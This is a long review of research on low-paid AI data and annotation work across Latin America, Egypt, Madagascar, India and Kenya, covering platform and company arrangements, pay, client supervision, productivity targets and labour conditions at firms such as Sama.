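Venezuelans did some of the lowest-paid work available. One common task, solving the captchas that websites use to check that a visitor is human, usually paid between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds each, that comes to between 18 and 54 cents an hour. The buyer might be a hacker who wanted to get past a website's defences. Taking selfies for face-recognition datasets paid better, at $3 to $5 a set, but workers worried about what else someone might do with the pictures.

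Tubaro and colleagues write in the Latin American article that even the smallest tasks compared well with local wages, but their figures make this less clear. Venezuelans in the survey earned an average of $70 a month from data work, while the article puts the country's average wage at $138. The two figures may come from different years, and inflation makes any comparison unreliable. Still, the average data worker does not seem to have earned more than the average employee. Venezuelans may have been drawn to data work because dollars kept their value, or because better local jobs were hard to find.

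At the time of the interviews, one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects because it wanted a more varied workforce and considered Venezuelan work unsatisfactory. While this temporary quota lasted, slow workers often found that the permitted tasks had run out before they could submit anything. Tubaro and colleagues think power cuts, slow connections and old computers caused the quality problems. An unhappy call-centre client could drop its supplier, but the platform had no Venezuelan supplier to drop, so it restricted every worker in the country, including those who had done nothing wrong.

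Workers found ways around these obstacles. They wrote scripts to get past the quota, and some disguised their location to pass as residents of neighbouring countries, at the risk of losing their accounts. They also taught one another. Relatives and neighbours took up the work together, and Venezuelans ran advice groups on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram that other Spanish speakers joined. An employer would normally have provided some of this training and support.

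Venezuela had no outsourcing industry, but its platform workers benefited from earlier public investment. Hugo Chávez's government, in power from 1999 to 2013, had widened access to education and given computers to young people. Of the Venezuelans in the survey, 63 percent had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. These graduates were available to platforms because they could no longer find work elsewhere in the economy.

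Venezuelan workers may still have been worse off without an outsourcing industry. No one negotiated for them, while companies in Madagascar negotiated large contracts, which gave the companies a little bargaining power and their staff steadier pay. But a Venezuelan company would have faced the same power cuts and perhaps had the same reputation.

### Argentina and Brazil

The Latin American article compares Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had collapsed. All three groups answered essentially the same questionnaire as a paid online task, which makes this comparison firmer than the one between Venezuela and Madagascar. The Brazilians were all users of Microworkers, an American platform, while the survey in the other two countries also used Clickworker. The respondents were 220 people in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela in 2021–22, and 477 in Brazil in 2023.

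| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income per person, 2022 | $12,932 | $9,455 | $3,459 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Earnings go mainly on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Earnings go mainly into savings | 55% | 34% | 24% |

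Argentines also wanted dollars, but mostly as an addition to a local income. Real wages fell by 19.3 percent between December 2020 and 2023. The government restricted the purchase of foreign currency, so a dollar was worth on average 98 percent more outside the official market in 2022. To benefit, a worker had to know how to use virtual wallets, cryptocurrencies and informal money changers. This favoured young, educated men who already had other work, and most of the money went into savings.

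In Brazil, where the currency was more stable, data work attracted people who had trouble earning enough in the ordinary job market. Almost two in five were unemployed, had no occupation or worked informally. Almost two-thirds of the women were responsible for children, and many fitted tasks into short gaps in the day. Brazilian workers averaged $112 a month for about 15.5 hours a week, or $1.67 an hour. The hourly figure is rough because a few people earned much more than the rest.

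These workers had no assigned shifts, but clients' office hours still affected when they worked. New tasks appeared during the day in the client's time zone, and more than a quarter of the Brazilians started work in the early morning to get them. Indian call-centre agents had worked at night for the same reason, but they knew they would have calls to answer.

### Egyptian companies with Chinese clients

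In Cairo, where an outsourcing industry already existed, several small firms did data work in their offices for clients that included companies in China and the Gulf. One owner said that workers in a suburban office checked the feeds of Chinese face-recognition cameras. Tubaro and colleagues could not establish whether the staff were checking a real system or doing the recognition themselves.

The firms hired university-educated people. At some firms, most workers were unmarried women who stayed two or three years before starting a family or moving away. Caribbean typists had stayed about as long.

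Egypt's face-checking work for China suggests that this trade does not always follow old colonial ties. China never ruled Egypt, and the work requires little shared language. Madagascar, by contrast, sells mainly to France, its former ruler, and 26 percent of its people speak French. Other evidence on Egypt is thin, since it comes from managers at three companies, who had an interest in describing their work as skilled and their clients as loyal.

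### When buyers want strangers and when they want partners

According to Tubaro and colleagues, the choice between a platform and a company depends mainly on the task. Clients use platforms when they need volume and variety, or when demand suddenly peaks. For example, a client that wants recordings of thousands of different voices gains nothing from knowing the speakers, and can explain the job in a paragraph. It may even prefer strangers, because a single office could not supply enough accents. Much of the work of preparing AI is like this, especially creating new data.

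Clients prefer embedded ties when workers have to see confidential material or understand how a product works. Someone who checks a voice assistant's transcripts hears customers' private conversations and learns where the product fails. A company selling an "automatic" service that people secretly perform has even more reason for discretion. Verification and impersonation therefore tend to go to companies with supervised staff, or to chains of intermediaries that fall between the two. The team call these chains "deep labour", and the French worker who reached an American client through intermediaries in four other countries was part of one.

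Quality also means different things in the two cases. A set of voice recordings needs variety, while checked transcripts need to be accurate and follow the client's rules, which is easier to achieve when the same people stay on the project.

The account explains the French evidence well, since simple preparation was common on marketplace platforms there and verification went through more complicated arrangements. It explains Madagascar less well. The companies in Antananarivo did verification, but their employees also typed product data for online shops and transcribed newspaper articles. By this reasoning, a client could have given these routine jobs to strangers. Some preparation was sensitive, such as updating maps for military use, but much of it was not.

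### Older industries or the buyer's needs

An older outsourcing industry does not fully explain how a country did data work either, because a country can evidently have both outsourcing companies and platform work. Brazil exports more outsourced computing services than any country except India, China and Malaysia, yet its data workers used more than fifty platforms. India had the world's best-known outsourcing industry and still supplied the second-largest group of workers on Mechanical Turk. The Brazilian survey reached only people who were already on a platform, so it can't show how much data work went to established companies.

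Data work in Madagascar was gathered in offices more because of the cost of an internet connection than because of the type of task. Casilli and colleagues found that many people there could not work from home because they lacked internet access. A company could share one connection among all its staff, so it made sense to bring even simple work into an office, whether or not the company had once run a call centre.

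Some of the smallest Malagasy businesses had no connection with call centres and grew out of international platforms. A worker with a good reputation on one of these platforms would take on more tasks than one person could do and pass them to relatives and friends in a living room or cybercafé.

Even so, the older outsourcing industry better explains where a client could find a company to hire. The formal data companies in Madagascar and Egypt worked in an industry that already had foreign customers, and Madagascar had tax exemptions for exporters. A client that wanted supervised staff in Venezuela would have had few companies to choose from. Once both companies and platforms were available, the buyer's needs explain which orders went to companies. Venezuela's currency had much more to do with why so many people there joined platforms, which neither of these factors explains.

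The study includes no country with expensive home internet and no outsourcing past. Such a country would provide a better test, because if many annotation companies appeared there anyway, the older outsourcing industry would look much less important.

### Platforms take on supervisors

Marketplace platforms had trouble with the work that clients most wanted to control. A client could not easily keep a new product secret from thousands of anonymous workers, or find out why some of them kept making the same mistake. Several platforms therefore began to sell managed services, in which the platform recruits, trains and supervises a group of workers for one project. Clickworker and Appen, two large international platforms, made this change after starting as self-service marketplaces. The platform where Tubaro and colleagues found their respondents also made it, after starting as a French version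 of Mechanical Turk.

Like a BPO supplier, a managed platform answers to the client for quality and puts someone in charge of the workers. This weakens the claim that crowdwork broke with outsourcing, because managed platforms had to bring back the supervision that marketplaces had promised to make unnecessary. Workers' contracts changed less. Platforms that trained and monitored people still generally did not employ them, so workers could have a supervisor and fixed standards without a guaranteed wage.

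Amazon also tried to adapt, and in 2018 it began promoting Mechanical Turk as a source of labels for customers of its machine-learning tools, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. A 2023 Swiss study, cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, found that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were completing tasks with AI models. Taking the majority answer from several workers offers little protection against this, since workers who consult similar models are likely to make the same mistakes.

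Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026. By then AI could do many of its simplest tasks, but companies still paid people to train models. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific were recruiting people for this work, some for their specialist knowledge. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of Mechanical Turk's users saw the banner announcing the closure in late August, and that most of the workers Kauffman came across heard the news from one another. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last answers. In its *Closure FAQs* (2026), Amazon Mechanical Turk promised to automatically approve any work they had not reviewed by then.

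## How clients control annotation companies in Madagascar and India, 2020 to 2025

Madagascar set up tax-free zones for textile factories in 1989. From the early 1990s, French companies opened branches there for digital publishing, which prepares text and images for electronic use. Malagasy companies later sold telephone customer support, remote sales and data entry to France. When French start-ups began looking for people to label images, companies in Antananarivo, the capital, added this to their services.

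Malagasy people own few of these companies. Research on the trade between Paris and Antananarivo, described in The Conversation, counted 48 digital-service businesses in the zones, of which French people own 26 and Malagasy people nine. At least some of the profit from the Malagasy end of the chain therefore goes to French owners, and French clients also gain from low prices.

Madagascar extended its tax rules directly from textiles to digital services and then to AI, so the continuity in policy is clear. The history of individual companies is harder to establish, because the count does not separate former call centres and publishers from businesses founded for AI work. Accounts of how the services industry began also differ. Tubaro says it started with call centres, whereas the article in The Conversation mentions publishing from the early 1990s. If the annotation companies grew out of publishing,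 their closest counterparts are the Barbadian offices that prepared scientific texts for Oxford University Press.

Madagascar's outsourcing industry was small when AI work arrived. According to Tubaro and colleagues, the country exported $73 million of computing services in 2018, and these exports grew by 65 percent between 2005 and 2019, or about 3.6 percent a year. According to the minutes of a round table held by the diaspora group Zama (2026), the whole outsourcing industry has about 200 companies and 15,000 jobs, and it failed to take off because of repeated political crises. The same minutes list 18 million outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, about ten times the usual figure, so the Malagasy numbers may be rough too.

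French-speaking graduates were the other attraction. The researchers apply Padios's idea of "colonial recall" to these graduates, although much of their labelling work involves no conversation with French customers.

### From a canteen in France to an office in Antananarivo

The most detailed account of this trade is *The problem with annotation*, by Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023). They did their fieldwork in 2021 and 2022, interviewing 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups and investigating two AI systems, a canteen checkout and an algorithm for detecting shoplifters. These interview counts come from the abstract, as the counts within the article are not fully consistent. The wider project included 30 interviews at 22 Parisian companies, 147 at ten Malagasy companies, and 296 questionnaires.

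The canteen checkout is a terminal that recognises the food on a diner's tray and calculates the bill. Work on it begins with a request from a canteen, the start-up's customer. The start-up turns the request into a labelling guide and sends it to Madagascar, where a team leader passes the instructions on to annotators. An expert checks the labelled images, and the start-up then revises the guide for the next batch.

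An invented case shows why the guide needs revising. Suppose a canteen charges more for cheese than for yoghurt, so the guide tells annotators to label them separately. Some annotators label a photograph of *fromage blanc*, a soft white cheese that French people eat much like yoghurt, as cheese, and others label it as yoghurt. The expert notices the inconsistency, the start-up asks the canteen what it charges for *fromage blanc*, and a line is added to the guide.

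Nobody could have written the complete guide in advance, because the difficult cases appeared only once people began labelling. In Gereffi and colleagues' terms, the task became more codifiable as labelling went on. A start-up may need a close relationship with its supplier while it works out the categories, but it can give orders and check compliance once the guide covers most cases. The relationship could therefore become more captive as annotators' questions help improve the instructions.

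Le Ludec and colleagues conclude that commercial AI does not displace employment by automating service jobs, but moves labour to poorer countries and lengthens the outsourcing chain. The canteen checkout supports the claim about moving labour better than the claim about displacement. Annotators in Antananarivo help do work that a cashier in France used to do, but the cashier may still lose the job. One team could also label images for many canteens, and might have less to do as the software improves. Two systems are enough to show that human work remains, but not how much or for how long.

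### Cameras that people watched

French shops bought the shoplifting detection system as an automatic product, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo detected the shoplifting themselves by watching the video nearly live.

Monitoring shop video for theft is close to a teleservice. Workers can process a tray photograph the next day, but a theft alert is of little use once the thief has left the shop. The supplier therefore needs enough people watching throughout opening hours, even when the shops are quiet, just as a call centre needs agents when nobody is calling. It also needs a reliable connection for the video. Madagascar is only one or two hours ahead of France, so its workers could cover French shopping hours without the night shifts that American customers imposed on Indian agents.

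The main difference from a call centre is that the camera company hid the existence of its workers, so the shops thought software was watching. Indian call centres had hidden where their workers were, but callers still knew they were speaking to a person.

The watchers' work could also have helped automate the task, as it did at Julie Desk, the French scheduling start-up. If the camera company kept their alerts as examples for its software, it was collecting training data while selling a remote security service.

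### How French clients supervised the work

The French start-ups used most of the methods that clients had used to control call centres, but they were more directly involved in managing their suppliers' staff.

| | Indian call centres, early 2000s | Malagasy annotation companies, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accent, manners and the client's script | The client's labelling rules |
| Performance software | Timed and recorded calls | Tracked annotators' work |
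| Contact with the client | Mostly live listening, scores and reports | Messages on Slack, a workplace chat service |
| Managers | Client staff mainly in its own subsidiaries | Client-appointed managers at outside suppliers |
| Unsatisfactory work | Lowered the agent's score | The client could reject it |

Training and performance software changed least. Companies in both trades train workers to follow one client's rules, then measure how well they do it. Casilli and colleagues found that around half of a Malagasy data worker's pay was a bonus tied to performance metrics, an arrangement they compare to older practices in manufacturing.

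Through Slack, a start-up in Paris could deal with a supplier's staff almost as directly as with colleagues in its own office. A call-centre client could listen to an agent and score the call, but usually left it to the supplier to talk to the agent. Direct messages let an annotator get a quick answer when the annotation guide is unclear. They also let the client give instructions without going through the supplier, which weakens the supplier's role as an intermediary.

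The researchers write in The Conversation that French clients managed the outsourced workers in a "quasi-direct manner" and imposed middle managers who looked after the start-ups' interests. Foreigners held most of these positions, either as employees of the client in France or as expatriates in Antananarivo. Other clients left middle management to more experienced contractors in French-speaking North Africa. Casilli and colleagues found many such intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia, where French companies had long run call centres. Call-centre experience may therefore have helped North Africans get the better jobs in annotation, although nobody has traced the managers' careers.

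For the Malagasy workers, this closed off promotion. They could often move sideways, for example from annotation to content moderation, but rarely into management.

Clients can reject a label and ask for another because the label stays in a file. They could do the same with data entry, but with images they can also change their minds about what counts as accurate. Call-centre work has no close equivalent to rejection, since a client could mark an agent down for a bad call only after it had happened.

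Le Ludec and colleagues report that the head of one French start-up wanted to "keep a hand on almost-employees". Casilli and colleagues also describe a "quasi-employee" relationship that spares the client the obligations French law imposes on employers. The start-up had as much control over the workers as it would have had over its own staff, without paying French wages or the cost of dismissing people when a project ended.

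### Low pay for a small part of the cost

Malagasy data workers mostly earned between €96 and €126 a month, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation. This range is safer to use than the hourly rates in the 2023 journal article, which are not fully consistent. Team supervisors, who were usually also Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much as the people they supervised.

Tubaro and colleagues found that data work in Madagascar paid about as much as other outsourcing jobs there, so AI companies seem to have adopted the going rate. Workers were often paid late, and their wages had not kept up with inflation. Brazilian platform workers surveyed in 2023 earned a similar amount working part-time, whereas Malagasy workers mostly did data work full-time. But Malagasy employees had an office, a computer and better social protection than people in informal jobs. The Conversation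 describes workers in formal companies as generally permanent staff, but Tubaro and colleagues say that contracts were often short because foreign orders fluctuated.

Le Ludec and colleagues put data work at only 1 to 5 percent of the client start-ups' costs. At 3 percent, a start-up could double what it pays for data work and its total costs would rise by only 3 percent, which suggests that the start-ups could have afforded to pay more. This fits Milberg and Winkler's argument about buyers' power over their suppliers.

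However, the share is small partly because wages are low. At the start of 2022, the French minimum wage was about €1,600 a month before deductions, 13 to 17 times what most of the Malagasy workers earned. If wages were the whole price and French workers were no faster, paying the French minimum wage would raise the 3 percent to between 38 and 50 percent of the original budget. A start-up could easily afford to raise wages in Antananarivo, but it might not be able to hire as many annotators in Paris.

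### Who pays when the work has to be done again

How a client pays determines who bears the cost of rejected labels. Clients of the Indian annotation centres described below usually paid for either a fixed volume of tasks or a fixed number of people. An invented example, with wages close to those in Madagascar, shows the difference.

Suppose a start-up orders labels for 48,000 images. An annotator labels 480 images in a shift, so the order takes 100 shifts. Each shift costs the supplier €10, half for the annotator's wage and half for the office, equipment and supervision. The client pays either 3 cents for each accepted image or €14.40 for each shift. If nothing has to be redone, the client pays the same total either way.

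| | Client pays | Supplier spends | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rework, either price | €1,440 | €1,000 | €440 |
| One image in five redone, price per image | €1,440 | €1,200 | €240 |
| One image in five redone, price per shift | €1,728 | €1,200 | €528 |
| Every image redone, price per image | €1,440 | €2,000 | –€560 |

Under per-image pricing, the supplier breaks even if 44 percent of the images need redoing and loses money if more do. This seems fair if its annotators were careless. But if the start-up forgot to mention *fromage blanc* in the guide, the supplier pays for the client's mistake. The client then has little financial reason to write the first version of the guide carefully, though mistakes may delay its project.

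The supplier can pass part of the loss on to its staff. Suppose half of the €5 wage is a bonus and rework does not count towards it. If one image in five has to be redone, the annotators lose €2.50 on each of the 20 extra shifts, or €50 in total, and the supplier keeps €290 instead of €240. The annotators work these extra shifts even though someone else may have made the decision that led to the rework.

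When clients pay by the shift, they pay for rework instead of the annotation company. This gives them a strong reason to set the pace of work, as call-centre clients did when they paid by the minute.

### Counting in two Indian centres

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) shows how clients and managers in India set and enforced such speeds. The study covers two annotation centres affiliated with a company called Data Futures in the paper, which was headquartered in Bangalore and worked through six centres in smaller cities and towns. Srravya Chandhiramowuli spent four weeks at the two centres between June and August 2022. The fieldwork included 160 hours of observation, conversations with 30 annotators, eight team leaders and seven managers, and nine longer interviews with senior staff.

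One centre had a team of nearly 100 people supporting shops without checkouts. Customers took what they wanted and left, and an AI system was supposed to bill them using cameras and weight sensors. When the system could not identify a shopper or work out a bill, an annotator in India watched the footage and corrected the system's output in near real time. The corrections also served as training data. Like the shoplifting cameras in France, this was a remote service to a shop, but here software did part of the work.

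The client rented a fixed number of people and told the centre each week how many it wanted on each shift. It usually wanted the most people between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., when North American shops were busy, and asked for more on match days because some shops were in stadiums. The centre had to fit annotators' six days off a month around these numbers, with no guarantee that the days would be consecutive or fall on a weekend.

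On this project, the client and the centre agreed on a maximum "average handling time", a term also used in call centres, for each type of task. Every day the centre sent team leaders a report that marked averages in green if they met the limit and in red if they exceeded it. In the researchers' sample report, whose figures were altered for confidentiality, the limit for checking a bill was 4.9 minutes, and the team's average exceeded it on all seven days shown.

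Projects with a steadier flow of work used hourly targets instead. Annotators entered their own totals in a shared spreadsheet, and a team leader reminded them to finish at least 25 tasks an hour before going to lunch. The client received daily totals for the team, while the supplier's managers could use each person's hourly figures to spot a slow tool or a confused annotator before the totals fell.

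Managers gave each annotator a combined score from 1 to 4 for productivity, accuracy and "goodwill", which included helping colleagues, complying with instructions and not taking unplanned leave. The Indian call centres had also scored agents' manners, but for how they treated customers rather than their employer.

Handling times, team leaders, quality analysts and quarterly business reviews have counterparts in call-centre management, but the study does not examine whether anyone at Data Futures or its clients brought them from that industry.

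### Fifty tasks an hour or seventy

The centre and its clients set targets through a process called benchmarking. When a client sent a new type of task, annotators worked on it for about an hour, and the centre proposed their average as the target. Work could start only after the client agreed.

On one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client expected 60 to 70. Working at 70 instead of 50 would cut an annotator's time for each task from 72 seconds to about 51. A client paying for people's time would save 29 percent. If it paid by the task, the supplier would keep the saving until the next price negotiation, as with calls.

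Even the centre's own figure was probably too high, because it came from people who had just started. Annotators might do the same task for weeks. A senior manager said that clients did not recognise how this repetition slowed annotators down, and that annotators could not "keep delivering the same count".

The supplier's managers were also in a weak position to argue. While team leaders resisted high targets, their superiors were asking the same clients for more work. One centre had started with five people on an e-commerce project in 2012 and had more than 1,500 working for that client ten years later, so it could not easily refuse the client's demands. At the other centre, managers had every task for the cashierless shops checked without charging the client, and reported 99.5 percent accuracy. They hoped the client would eventually pay for the checkers, but it was not yet doing so when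 Chandhiramowuli visited.

The study's evidence about clients comes from the supplier's side, and senior managers helped choose the projects that Chandhiramowuli observed. The client decided which estimate to accept, though it could plausibly argue that annotators had good reason to work slowly during a benchmark.

Indian workers had better prospects of promotion than those in Madagascar, and many team leaders and managers had started as annotators at the same centre. India's large outsourcing industry may explain this, since clients were used to leaving management to Indian companies. Data Futures also handled the clients from Bangalore, so there was less need for a French-style start-up manager.

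### Offices in smaller towns

Annotation could spread to places that call centres had mostly avoided. FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* notes that labelling images often does not require spoken English, so companies can recruit in towns where few people would pass a call-centre interview. One such company, iMerit, had 5,500 staff in India, Bhutan and the United States. According to a NASSCOM report cited in the article, over 80 percent of data annotation employees came from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds.

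More than half of the staff at the two Data Futures centres were women. Jobs close to home made it harder for some women to move away. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes a woman in her early twenties, called Ashima in the article, who planned to leave Chittoor for a master's degree in Chennai. Then a data company opened an office in her town, and her family asked why she still needed to move. She stayed and came to regret it. Chandhiramowuli told BehanBox that in many cases local work "came in the way of women seeking that independence". The number of jobs in a town is therefore an incomplete measure of what women gained, though this does not mean that most would have preferred to leave.

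A 2025 report by the recruitment company Randstad, cited by BehanBox, found that job openings, including those outside annotation, had risen by nearly 42 percent in smaller cities like Nagpur and Indore, compared with 19 percent in the largest cities.

### Agreement as a test of quality

A client that doubts a label can have other people label the same image and take a majority vote, as the ImageNet team did. When two typists disagreed in the double keying of the 1980s, someone could check the paper to see who was right, but a person checking an image label may see exactly what the annotators saw and be equally unsure.

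Agreement can also look better than it is, because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators decide whether shoppers took an item, and each answers "yes" 90 percent of the time. Even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" in 81 percent of cases and both say "no" in 1 percent, so they would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistical measure, corrects for this by dividing the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. If the two annotators actually agreed 91 percent of the time, their agreement would be 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, giving a kappa of 0.5.

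Three labels cost about three times as much as one, so a client has to decide which images justify the expense. At the Indian centres, senior reviewers checked annotators' answers. If a reviewer changed an answer, it counted as an error and lowered the original annotator's accuracy rate. This costs less than having three people label every image, but it assumes that the reviewer is right.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-learning researchers more generally make the same mistake, falling into a "consensus trap" by treating disagreement between annotators as "technical noise" when it may contain important information. They reviewed work published between 2020 and 2025 at seven academic venues, starting from 30,897 records.

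How strong this objection is depends on the question. If three annotators disagree about whether a shopper put an apple back, at least one is wrong, and a clearer video would settle it. If they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, they may all have understood it. A majority vote then keeps the most common view among the annotators and discards the others. The canteen's *fromage blanc* is a third case, because the canteen can decide what to charge for it.

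### How much annotators decide

A model learns from each label, so an annotator's judgement becomes part of the product in a way that a call-centre agent's usually does not. Agents on basic accounts read from a script, and a good answer to one caller did not change the software's output for the next.

The Indian study gives good evidence that this work requires judgement. Annotators often turned their monitors towards a neighbour to ask whether a blurred bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. In one video, an adult entered a shop with three children, who ran about adding things to the basket while the adult put some back. Several annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child. The centre's records could not credit a group because they assigned every answer to one person.

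The scoring system also discouraged annotators from using their judgement. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products were the same, but neither she nor her colleagues could tell whether one was a film or a video game. One colleague advised her to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. The client was paying annotators to resolve cases that were difficult for its software, but the penalties gave them a reason to avoid the hardest ones.

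In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) examine the same question at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues summarise this research as showing that unequal power prevents annotators from making any meaningful contribution of their own, so it is a mistake to blame biased datasets on individual workers' opinions. Both companies practised impact sourcing, as did the Indian centres. Such companies were the most willing to give the researchers access, perhaps because their social mission reflected well on them, and workers at other companies may have even less influence.

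These findings are compatible if one separates individual labels from categories. Annotators decide whether an object is a cheese or a yoghurt, but the client chooses those two categories and decides what to do with anything that fits neither. Annotators can influence the categories only if someone listens to their questions. The canteen start-up had a procedure for revising its guide, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* reports that companies which accepted workers' feedback found and corrected errors more quickly. Call-centre agents also knew where a script failed, but they had less opportunity to change it because it was meant to stay the same for every caller.

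Annotators' influence over the client's guide does not necessarily help them earn more. People who have worked on a dataset for months know its difficult cases better than anyone, but they can become easier to replace each time the client adds one of their answers to the guide, because a newcomer can then learn it by reading. The client can also send the improved guide to another supplier and ask for a lower price.

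## Kenya from transcription to AI data and content moderation, 2008 to 2026

Sama, one of the largest AI data companies in East Africa, began in 2008 as a charity called Samasource. Leila Janah founded it to find digital work in rich countries and give it to people who could not get ordinary jobs. Some of Nairobi's older outsourcing companies had too few foreign clients of their own and came to depend on Samasource for orders. By 2023, Sama was a for-profit company with 2,000 to 4,000 employees in East Africa and worked mainly on training data for computer vision (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023, *The poverty of ethical AI*).

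Those early orders link Sama to the call-centre industry Kenya had built, although they weren't necessarily for AI. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* gives the company's name in Kenya as Samasource Kenya EPZ. EPZ normally stands for export processing zone, which also suggests a link to earlier offshoring, since Sama may have had the kind of tax privileges that Caribbean governments once gave to typing offices.

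CloudFactory, another AI data supplier, also adopted impact sourcing, the practice of hiring poor or disadvantaged people for outsourced work. But Muldoon and colleagues did their fieldwork only at Sama, whose history is much better documented.

### The promise of impact sourcing

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, funded reports and conferences on impact sourcing and promoted the practice in Africa. Janah, who helped develop it, had seen outsourcing make billions for a few businessmen and wanted more of the money to reach the poor as wages. She thought a secure job at a living wage would help them more than an expensive aid programme.

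In a 2012 survey by the consultancy Accenture, clients ranked cost and quality above social aims. Impact-sourcing companies could compete on cost partly because they took short, irregular jobs that other BPO companies did not want. Typical tasks then included transcribing audio files and editing product databases. Image labelling suited the same companies because a client may need hundreds of people for one dataset and none once it is finished.

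Janah promised workers secure jobs, but the companies won orders by accepting irregular work, so from the start someone had to bear the cost of the gaps between projects.

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2020 and found that people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40 percent more on average than those who did not. Sama says its workers earn 3.6 times as much as they did before they joined, but that comparison would include any rise they might have had anyway.

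### Sama's centres in 2023

Muldoon and colleagues visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, in April and May 2023. They interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama had invited them, arranged most of the interviews and provided the meeting rooms, an arrangement likely to favour the company. The researchers also found current and former employees without Sama's help and compared the accounts.

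Sama said it paid a living wage, enough for a worker and family to live decently. Its own staff put this at 27,469 shillings a month in Kenya for 2022, about $201. One worker's payslip showed a base salary of 23,805 shillings, about $27 a month less, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the living wage once Sama counted benefits and average bonuses. But a worker who misses the targets may not get the bonus, and still has the same living expenses.

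Managers told the researchers that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of a week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for the next project, sometimes for months.

The working day ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a 20-minute tea break and 40 minutes for lunch. Software recorded whether each person was working, idle, on another website or in the bathroom. Workers who missed a daily target might stay an extra hour without pay, and those who fell behind over a week might come in for five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. When workers complained of tiredness, managers warned them that they would lose their jobs if the client left. Workers also reported sexual harassment.

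Even so, people who had worked elsewhere considered Sama one of the better employers. Managers said it paid 10 to 15 percent above the going rate for BPO work. Muldoon and colleagues did not study Sama's competitors systematically, but they suspect that conditions there were similar or worse.

They blame competition. A client can move annotation across the world for a small saving, so a supplier that offers long contracts and higher wages risks losing the order. This is a good explanation of why a decent employer would struggle to offer much better terms than its competitors, but a weaker one of why Sama advertised a living wage that it did not always pay. A senior employee said that the company had some flexibility and liked to use it to pay slightly less. Indian call-centre managers had also said that clients left them no choice, but both they and Sama had at least a little choice.

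### Fairwork's follow-up in 2025

The visit was part of Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford that scores companies out of ten on their treatment of workers. Sama at first scored zero. After seeing the findings, Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to five. Fairwork (2025) then reassessed the company and gave it three.

| Area | 2023 | 2025 | What was still missing in 2025 |
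|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | A living wage that allows for feeding dependants |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Paid leave and health insurance for casual workers |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | Permanent contracts and severance pay |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Evidence that new rules had changed managers' behaviour |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | A recognised workers' body independent of management |

The lower score does not show that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies in force and promises that had led to real improvements. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 commitments. The samples also differed. Sama agreed to take part in the second assessment but did not allow site visits or a survey of all its staff. Fairwork instead found 32 workers through unions, researchers and social media, and workers with complaints were probably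 more likely to come forward.

Some conditions had clearly improved. The lowest monthly salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings from August 2025, about 50% more than the starting pay a worker had reported two years earlier. Sama had stopped monitoring screens and now matched contracts to the length of projects, so people on long projects no longer had to renew every month or two.

In the earlier example of rejected labels, annotators worked extra shifts without earning a bonus for them. Sama's workers said that time spent correcting tasks, in meetings and even in "wellness" sessions could go entirely unpaid. When Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count all such time as paid work. If managers apply the rule, Sama will bear the cost of rework instead of its staff, and will have more reason to object when a client's instructions are unclear.

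Sama also introduced software that sets daily targets from a team's average performance, intending to keep targets achievable in normal hours. But if workers hurry because they fear being put on the bench, the average rises, and the software could set a higher target for everyone.

The bench remained, and Sama still offered no permanent contracts, even to long-serving workers, and paid no severance when it did not renew a contract. It had adopted a policy that allowed staff to join a union and bargain collectively, but workers still feared losing their jobs if they tried. One said that managers answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama promised not to consider a worker's complaints when deciding whether to renew a contract, and to give workers yearly figures on how it handled grievances. In all, Fairwork recorded 22 changes or commitments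 during the second assessment.

The studies by Muldoon and colleagues and by Fairwork come from the same project, so they do not independently confirm each other. But Sama changed its rules in response to many of the criticisms, which makes it unlikely that the workers invented them.

### Facebook's moderation moves to Majorel

Sama also moderated Facebook posts. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that the company handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Moderators had to understand posts in languages such as Hausa and Zulu, so they needed local knowledge that labelling a photograph of a car does not require.

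In January 2023 Sama announced that it would lay off more than 200 moderators in Nairobi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave the work to Majorel, a customer-service outsourcing company that also moderated TikTok videos in Kenya.

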